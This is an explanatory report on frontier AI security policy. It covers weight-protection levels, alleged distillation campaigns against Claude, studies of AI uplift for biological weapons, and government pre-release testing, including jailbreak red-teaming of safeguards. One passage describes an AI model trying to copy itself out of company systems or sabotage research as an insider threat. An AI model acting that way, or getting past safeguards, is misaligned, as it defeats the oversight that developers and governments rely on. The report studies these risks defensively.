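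The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies had reached roughly SL3 by 2026. It credits Anthropic with parts of SL4, such as letting computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so across its network, while SL4 requires the limits to be in hardware. The estimate is an outsider's, based on public documents, and companies keep the details of their defences secret.

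The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights, but they were failures of routine care, which RAND expects a company to have mastered before it attempts the higher security levels.

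Vetting has also been loose. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use models without the usual biological-weapons filters. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had screened these workers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The workers could query the models but not copy them.

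OpenAI's policy requires extra security, even during development, for any model that has reached its "Critical" level of danger or that OpenAI expects to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds few details about the extra measures. Those details became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported.

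Anthropic is unusually open in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* about how much its security still needs to improve. It aims to make major improvements to the security of its internal systems by July 2027. It also considers it plausible that by early 2027 its models could automate the work of large research teams, which would make the models far more valuable to steal. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", and the same is probably true of its competitors.

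### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2025 a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, formed to work on it, with advisers who included former officials and people from AI companies. A year later it published the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft builds on the NIST catalogue of controls that federal agencies use. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that companies must plan years ahead, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

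The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To resist such an attacker, the developer would do its research on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit inside that network in smaller "enclaves" that run only approved code. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted drives instead of cables. This could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, unless engineers find a way for the sites to exchange data much less often.

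Today's chips are another obstacle. An SL5 chip would keep the weights encrypted until they reached its own protected memory, so an attacker who controlled the rest of the server could not read them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on the server's main processor for this protection, and chipmakers do not claim that their chips can resist an attacker with physical access. New security features take years to design, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

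The draft proposes five tiers of staff vetting, but says it is unclear whether any private company can screen people well enough without government help. It also describes a newer insider threat, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. Many of the same barriers would help against such a model, but the draft leaves defences specific to this threat for later.

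Anthropic has tested some of these ideas. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years and postponed part of the work to concentrate on ordinary improvements. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation slows its staff, but it had done little on the physical security that should go with them. It said it would soon run some models in isolated environments. It has also built a working tool that checks whether answers come from the intended weights.

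This is progress, but time is short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation avoids all these defences because the attacker uses the model as a customer would. The method is legitimate when the developer agrees, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

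In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing it on an industrial scale. They had allegedly held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use and operating a computer |
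| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That month, OpenAI also told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was distilling its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

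If each of the 16 million exchanges produced about 1,000 words, the copiers would have collected roughly 21 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 700 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace basic training, but it can teach a model particular skills at the end of it. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could be useful, and 13 million could be very useful.

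Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which it matched to named researchers. It has not published these records, and it has commercial and political reasons to make the accusation. It argues, for example, that China's progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore does not show that chip controls have failed. The campaigns make that plausible, but they don't establish how much of the progress depends on American models.

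Distillation also copies dangerous abilities less directly than theft does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a model's refusals may limit what a copier can learn about the most harmful subjects. Anthropic worries instead that the copy will lack the original's safeguards. Both can be right, because a copier learns little about making a virus from a model that won't discuss it, but programming skill transfers easily and is useful for hacking.

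The government's main public response was to promise, in the June 2026 presidential memorandum, to help willing companies counter distillation. Shared intelligence could help companies recognise resellers sooner. But a memorandum cannot create a new offence, and existing law is poorly suited to distillation.

The law on extracting a model's abilities is less clear than some press reports suggested. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the developers had extracted Claude's abilities "illegally", while Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Terms of service are a contract, and an American company can close an account that breaks them, but it would struggle to enforce a judgment in China against a developer that hid its identity by using a reseller. Copyright offers little help because American law does not protect text without a human author. Trade secret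 law is hard to apply to answers that the company gives to anyone who pays.

Export law is also poorly suited to preventing distillation. It doesn't restrict a model's answer to a question about a spreadsheet, and a single answer becomes valuable only alongside thousands of others. Requiring a licence for each conversation would be absurd. Officials could instead blacklist companies for distilling, or require AI and cloud companies to check who their customers are, but resellers exist to get around such checks.

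Fortune (2026) noted that illicit distillation is hard to separate from standard industry practice, and AI companies have trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing without permission. This weakens their complaint that distillation is unfair more than it weakens the security argument against it. A government can reasonably object to a rival's army gaining better models, regardless of how the American developer got its data.

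### What governments could do

Companies have good reasons to protect their weights, but Nevo argues that they will spend too little on it. They bear only part of the harm if a hostile state steals or sabotages a model, and a company that slows down for security may fall behind one that doesn't. He wants government to make up the shortfall, mostly by doing things that companies cannot.

Sharing intelligence with AI companies is the cheapest measure. Biden's 2024 memorandum (reproduced in AGORA) ordered a review of intelligence priorities so that agencies would look harder for foreign threats to these companies. The Cipher Brief suggests giving companies classified briefings, creating a centre where they could exchange warnings, and formally designating AI as critical infrastructure. Anthropic made a similar request in its earlier post *Frontier Model Security*. Warnings help only companies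 that can act on them, so sharing intelligence works best alongside the other measures.

Vetting would fill a gap that, according to the SL5 draft, companies may be unable to fill themselves. Nevo notes that American nuclear plants already screen workers under federal rules, which could be a model for AI. But strict vetting would fall hardest on foreign researchers, who make up much of the industry's workforce. In his memorandum, Biden called attracting them a national security priority. Screening only the few dozen people who can copy weights would cost much less than screening whole companies.

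Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems four times a year, using the methods a hostile state would. These attacks would provide the missing evidence, since a company's claim to have reached SL3 or SL4 means little until a capable attacker has tried to disprove it. Some companies will hesitate to let intelligence agencies into their systems, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has probably made them warier.

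The most expensive proposal is a government-owned data centre secure enough for SL5, which Nevo says would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would start with small prototypes that run trained models but don't train new ones. The prototypes could also house a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous after training.

Governments can also set minimum standards. The EU's code of practice and some state laws already include security duties for large developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a definition of "critical safety incident" that includes the theft of a covered model's weights. Requiring developers to report such thefts would be a modest step, but governments need to know about a theft before they can respond to it.

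Export controls on model weights do less to prevent theft, because thieves can ignore licensing rules. They can still require a company to secure the copies it keeps in foreign data centres, as the withdrawn diffusion rule would have done. The US government still seeks to control access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British think tank RUSI, describes an American export-control directive on access to a frontier model as a direct expression of the government's control over AI companies. Such powers are better suited to deciding which foreign customers may use a model than to keeping spies out.

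### Is it worth the cost?

Security can slow research. Staff who can't copy a model to their own machine, install a new tool or discuss results freely will get less done, and good researchers may leave. Among the measures RAND considered for SL4 and SL5, those that hurt productivity and collaboration caused the most disagreement. The best solution is to restrict access to the weights but not to everything around them. Most researchers don't need to read a model's parameters, and a well-designed interface lets them run experiments without doing so. Protecting research ideas hinders research much more, because it means restricting what colleagues tell each other.

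Cost is a weaker objection, since tens of billions of dollars is far less than the value of a leading developer such as OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. A more serious worry is that a developer could spend the money and still fail to keep out the most capable states. Even then, defences that force an attacker to commit years of work and its best people would make theft rarer and stop the many weaker attackers entirely. However, RAND cautions against assuming that each theft is very expensive for the attacker, because states reuse the same tools against many targets.

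Open-weight models are the strongest reason to spend less on protecting weights. The best are months behind the best closed models, so a thief often gains only months. This makes an ordinary released model less valuable to steal, and its defences need to hold only until open models catch up. This reasoning applies much less to an unreleased model that is well ahead, or to one that can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. A six-month lead matters a great deal if defenders use it to fix their systems.

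The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls on powerful models concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Governments can protect weights without neglecting those repairs, but if they fund only the protection, they will waste the time it gives them.

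## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

AI chatbots now beat most virologists on tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and they help beginners write much better plans. It is less clear how much this helps in a laboratory. In the largest public trial, beginners with chatbots completed the laboratory work no more often than beginners with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and too few people in either group succeeded for the result to be conclusive. Trained scientists probably gain more from AI, although researchers have measured this less.

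### Two kinds of help

"Uplift" means how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who can already look it up.

General chatbots might guide unskilled people through published steps. Biological AI tools such as Evo 2 might help skilled people design something new. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for each danger. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known biological or chemical weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

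Researchers can measure fairly directly how much AI helps beginners. They recruit volunteers, give half of them a chatbot, and ask everyone to do harmless tasks that need skills similar to those for making a biological weapon. They can't use this method to test whether AI helps skilled users design new weapons, because a participant who succeeded would have designed one. The evidence on skilled users therefore comes from harmless design problems and from experts' opinions of written plans. The samples are also tiny, because there are few such specialists to recruit.

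### Exam scores and written plans

Early trials found that chatbots gave little help. In January 2024 RAND reported on 12 teams of three people who spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack. Some teams could use one of two chatbots, while others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans and thought all of them badly flawed. The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, differences that could be due to chance. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because their models were far weaker than today's and the chatbots in RAND's trial often refused to answer.

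Concern grew in April 2025, when the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To get a question right, a person or model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. A list of five has 32 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

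Virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and free use of the internet. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57 per cent in April 2026. Progress has since been slow, with Mythos 5.1 scoring 58 per cent in September.

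Government testers have seen similar results on other tasks. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. CAISI has published less, but in a joint test with UK AISI in November 2024, it found that a Claude model trailed human experts on most biology research tasks but did better at handling DNA and protein sequences.

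Newer models also give people much more help with written work. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded in its report on the model's tests, *System card* (2025), that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The institute credited no trial of this kind to the other six developers it examined, though it apparently did not count OpenAI's test of GPT-4.

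UK AISI asked non-experts to write plans for recreating a virus from scratch. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan as those without it, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The fourfold estimate is rough, because ten of the participants did most of the shorter tests and a few people found some test questions online. However, these flaws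 alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Fewer researchers have tested whether AI helps with hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic genetic task with or without AI. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to measure whether AI made a difference.

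*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any chatbot from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI blocked. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

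The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Active Site had designed the trial around assumed success rates, and forecasters had made their own predictions:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse, but one more success would have made the groups nearly equal. With so few successes, the results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the dramatic effect many people expected,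 but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress through 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the others on 21 of them. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

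A model's good test score doesn't guarantee that it can help a beginner succeed in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions and include the details a model needs, but a beginner often doesn't know which details matter and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory work also takes manual or visual skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a chatbot a picture of their work. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on purely computer-based tasks, where models alone often beat the novices using them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what such tests measure and the danger that policymakers want to estimate.

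Bad advice also explains some of the failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed notebooks and chat records from a task in which participants had to choose the right genetic material on a computer before working with it by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate in the lab work may have been as high as 41 per cent.

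That figure is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But it suggests that a chatbot with better advice would have helped more people finish, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Active Site expected to have data from a new trial of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page by the research training programme MATS. Until it publishes those data, the best laboratory evidence is about models that developers have since replaced several times.

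### Help for trained scientists

People with laboratory experience can spot more of a model's mistakes, so they should benefit more from using it. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In another Anthropic trial the following spring, experts with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it, but none of the plans was fully workable.

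In June 2026 Anthropic reported on a defensive exercise with Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored every team that had one. The judges estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

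The enormous apparent saving depends on the judges' guess of 72.5 days, because no team did the exercise without AI. Six teams are also too few for a reliable comparison. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better.

Results on planning attacks were less impressive. Five three-person teams that used Mythos 5 mostly reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. Biology experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. None considered it equal to a world-leading specialist. The model sometimes gave figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or were guesses, and users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to catch the errors.

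Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached its lower threshold because it cannot confidently rule that out. It concluded that the model does not reach the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. That conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and Anthropic, which sells the model, made the final decision.

General models are also getting better at design problems that once needed specialised tools. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given 57 skilled people one such problem, which uses harmless RNA. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of those people at predicting how well the RNA sequences would work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient,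 though this applies only to that procedure and not to research as a whole. UK AISI found that recent models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Most evidence on specialised biological tools comes from ordinary science. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. AI can therefore help design a working virus, but this took an expert team, a well-studied natural virus to start from and extensive laboratory testing. Designs alone are much easier to produce. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery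 model, run in reverse, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though the researchers did not make them.

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they suggest that tests limited to beginners miss part of the problem.

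### Why experts disagree

Those who fear AI-assisted attacks argue that a pathogen that spreads between people could kill millions, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters. They also point out how quickly models went from giving little help to outscoring virologists. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat.

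Sceptics answer that knowledge was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs practical skill, equipment and dangerous material, and very few have obtained all three. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare in the 1990s, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. Anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced government biodefence scientist. Many thousands of people have had comparable training since then without attacking anyone. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

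The two sides interpret this history differently. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if they could, and that 50,000 people have the skills. The expected number of people with both the skills and the intention is 0.05, so decades without an attack would not be surprising. If AI gave the same skills to 5 million people, the expected number would be 5. The rarity of past attacks is therefore quite reassuring if the number of capable people grows by half, but offers little reassurance if it grows a hundredfold. Sceptics can reply that no trial has shown AI giving anyone the full set of skills. The calculation also assumes that beginners are as determined as people who have spent years in training.

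Small improvements on each task can also add up to a large one over a long project. If an attack needed ten steps and a beginner had a 50 per cent chance at each, about 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If AI raised each chance to 60 per cent, about 6 in 1,000 would, though more than 99 per cent would still fail. This example is simplified, because real steps aren't independent and people can retry them.

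Sceptics see the laboratory trial as the only large test of what matters, and note that access to some of the best chatbots of 2025 did not help more beginners finish. They add that Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, so a real attacker would have a harder time. Their opponents say that the models gave bad advice that newer ones don't give, that the trial was too small to detect a doubling, and that a determined attacker would not stop after eight weeks.

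The trial also gives mixed evidence on whether a lack of hands-on skill prevents misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The cell culture results support them, since more than half of the 76 people without AI taught themselves a task that experts had expected to require a teacher. But only 5 of the 76 completed all the core tasks, which supports the view that inexperience is a barrier. If people can learn a skill from videos, AI adds less to the danger, even though the danger is greater than experts had assumed.

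Forecasters who study the question expect AI to have a smaller effect on real attacks than in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller increase seems reasonable because an attacker also needs motive and materials, though these forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial.

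On the evidence so far, mid-2025 models probably gave beginners modest uplift, as the sceptics argued. There is much less evidence for the sceptics' view of current models or trained scientists. The results on written work suggest that uplift has grown since the trial, but nobody can say by how much.

### Does defence keep up?

AI can also help people detect and stop an outbreak. In October 2026 the British government announced a non-profit AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million. The companies' share consists mostly of computing power, model credits and technical help, so the lab may have to pay for experiments and equipment largely with the government's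 money.

Software can search genetic sequences from patients or waste water for signs of a new or engineered pathogen. This can reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise a pattern, but only where there is a network to collect and sequence samples, which better models do not provide.

Vaccines show the limits of faster design more clearly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, so a model that made the design instant would have saved less than a week. AI could save much more time on a disease for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine. It might also help researchers plan trials and choose the best candidates to test. The new laboratory will work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare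 for health emergencies, which could shorten the slower stages.

AI may also help with attribution, or working out who made an engineered organism. In a 2020 competition, the best programs included the correct laboratory in their top ten guesses for a piece of engineered DNA about 95 per cent of the time. They learned each laboratory's design habits from DNA it had already shared. The method could therefore help deter a scientist with a record of published work, but it would be little use against a beginner without one. Attribution is not among the British laboratory's initial priorities.

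Defence will probably arrive more slowly than the threat. Users can try a more capable chatbot on the day it is released, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Safeguards can also slow defenders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets a version of the company's best model with strong biology restrictions, and that researchers must apply for the less restricted one. But attackers also have to wait for living cells to grow, which gives governments some time to stockpile protective masks and improve the ventilation of buildings. These measures would help against almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered.

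## What do governments require before a powerful model is released?

No Western government makes developers get permission before they release a powerful model. American and British officials test many of the leading models before launch, but only with the developers' consent. The EU, California and New York have binding laws, which mostly require developers to assess the dangers themselves and report what they find. The company that built a model still largely decides whether it reaches the public, even if the model has dangerous biological or hacking abilities.

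### How a government test works

A test of a closed model starts with an agreement on what the testers may see and whom they may tell. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. After signing, the developer gives the testers early access, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses every question about viruses may be able to answer many of them in detail without its safeguards, so testers have to measure its abilities and its safeguards separately.

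Most of CAISI's results stay private. One exception is its detailed *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese company. Z.ai had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on its own servers without an agreement with Z.ai.

To measure hacking ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. A second test, CTF-Archive, consists of puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system. These were the scores, in per cent:

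| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

CAISI also combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve it about ten times out of eleven. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

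Real attackers have to combine many such steps. UK AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts. It completed another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

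Testers measure biological ability with written plans, uplift trials and questions about laboratory methods. For GLM-5.2, CAISI published only how readily and in how much detail the model answered sensitive biological questions, without grading whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did.

The testers also try to break the safeguards. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The model refused most of them, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which don't mention a victim. Testing only one kind of request would have led to the wrong conclusion about the safeguards.

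UK AISI's staff spend longer on this and invent their own attacks. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, they found a way past every system they tested, though the time they needed to find a general jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A determined user would probably still put in that much time, though a casual user would not.

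Finally, the testers send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to strengthen the safeguards before launch and when to release the model.

### Testers without a veto

Governments set up both CAISI and UK AISI by executive decision rather than by statute, and could close them the same way. UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release and works closely with Britain's cyber security centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

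CAISI has a far smaller budget, but it can draw on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, and it can test models in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. If either institute found that a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon, it could warn the developer and its own government, but it couldn't stop the release.

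In June 2026 Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second American channel, the voluntary 30-day scheme run by national security agencies. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access, so the government could see a model well before the public does. Several press and legal summaries instead described the 30 days as falling before public release.

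Officials had considered a stronger measure. Some had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The draft gave the government 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

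According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the finished framework covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking, so only CAISI's agreements would apply.

Critics disagree about whether the order does too little or too much. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, complained that companies can still release powerful models under it, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A later president or Congress could fairly easily make that system compulsory.

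The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes, and that no public criteria determine who counts as a trusted partner. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the developers for money, should do the assessments, and that NIST should publish criteria for partners. This would take some time, but the delay seems reasonable given that the system's results are otherwise secret.

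### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and other widely used software. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

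Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, and the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. No law required Anthropic to ask permission, but it was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reasons to avoid another dispute, so an informal objection could work much like a veto. The government also has some formal power over access through export controls, which it used for the frontier-model directive that RUSI discussed.

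Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Their main argument, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests but its launch caused much less alarm. CAISI's scores partly support them, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles, but Mythos was far better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI also found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that it was better at finding them in practice.

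Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Its safeguards passed some sensitive requests to a weaker model. Approved users could get Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

Staged release gave defenders a head start, and it's hard to see how an ordinary launch would have been better for them. But one company decided who got it, which was a weakness, and large technology firms were better placed to benefit than a rural hospital or a small water company. To address this, the June order gives the government a role in choosing the trusted partners and directs agencies to help such organisations get access. The arrangement is still voluntary, so another developer with an equally capable model could skip it.

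### What the law requires

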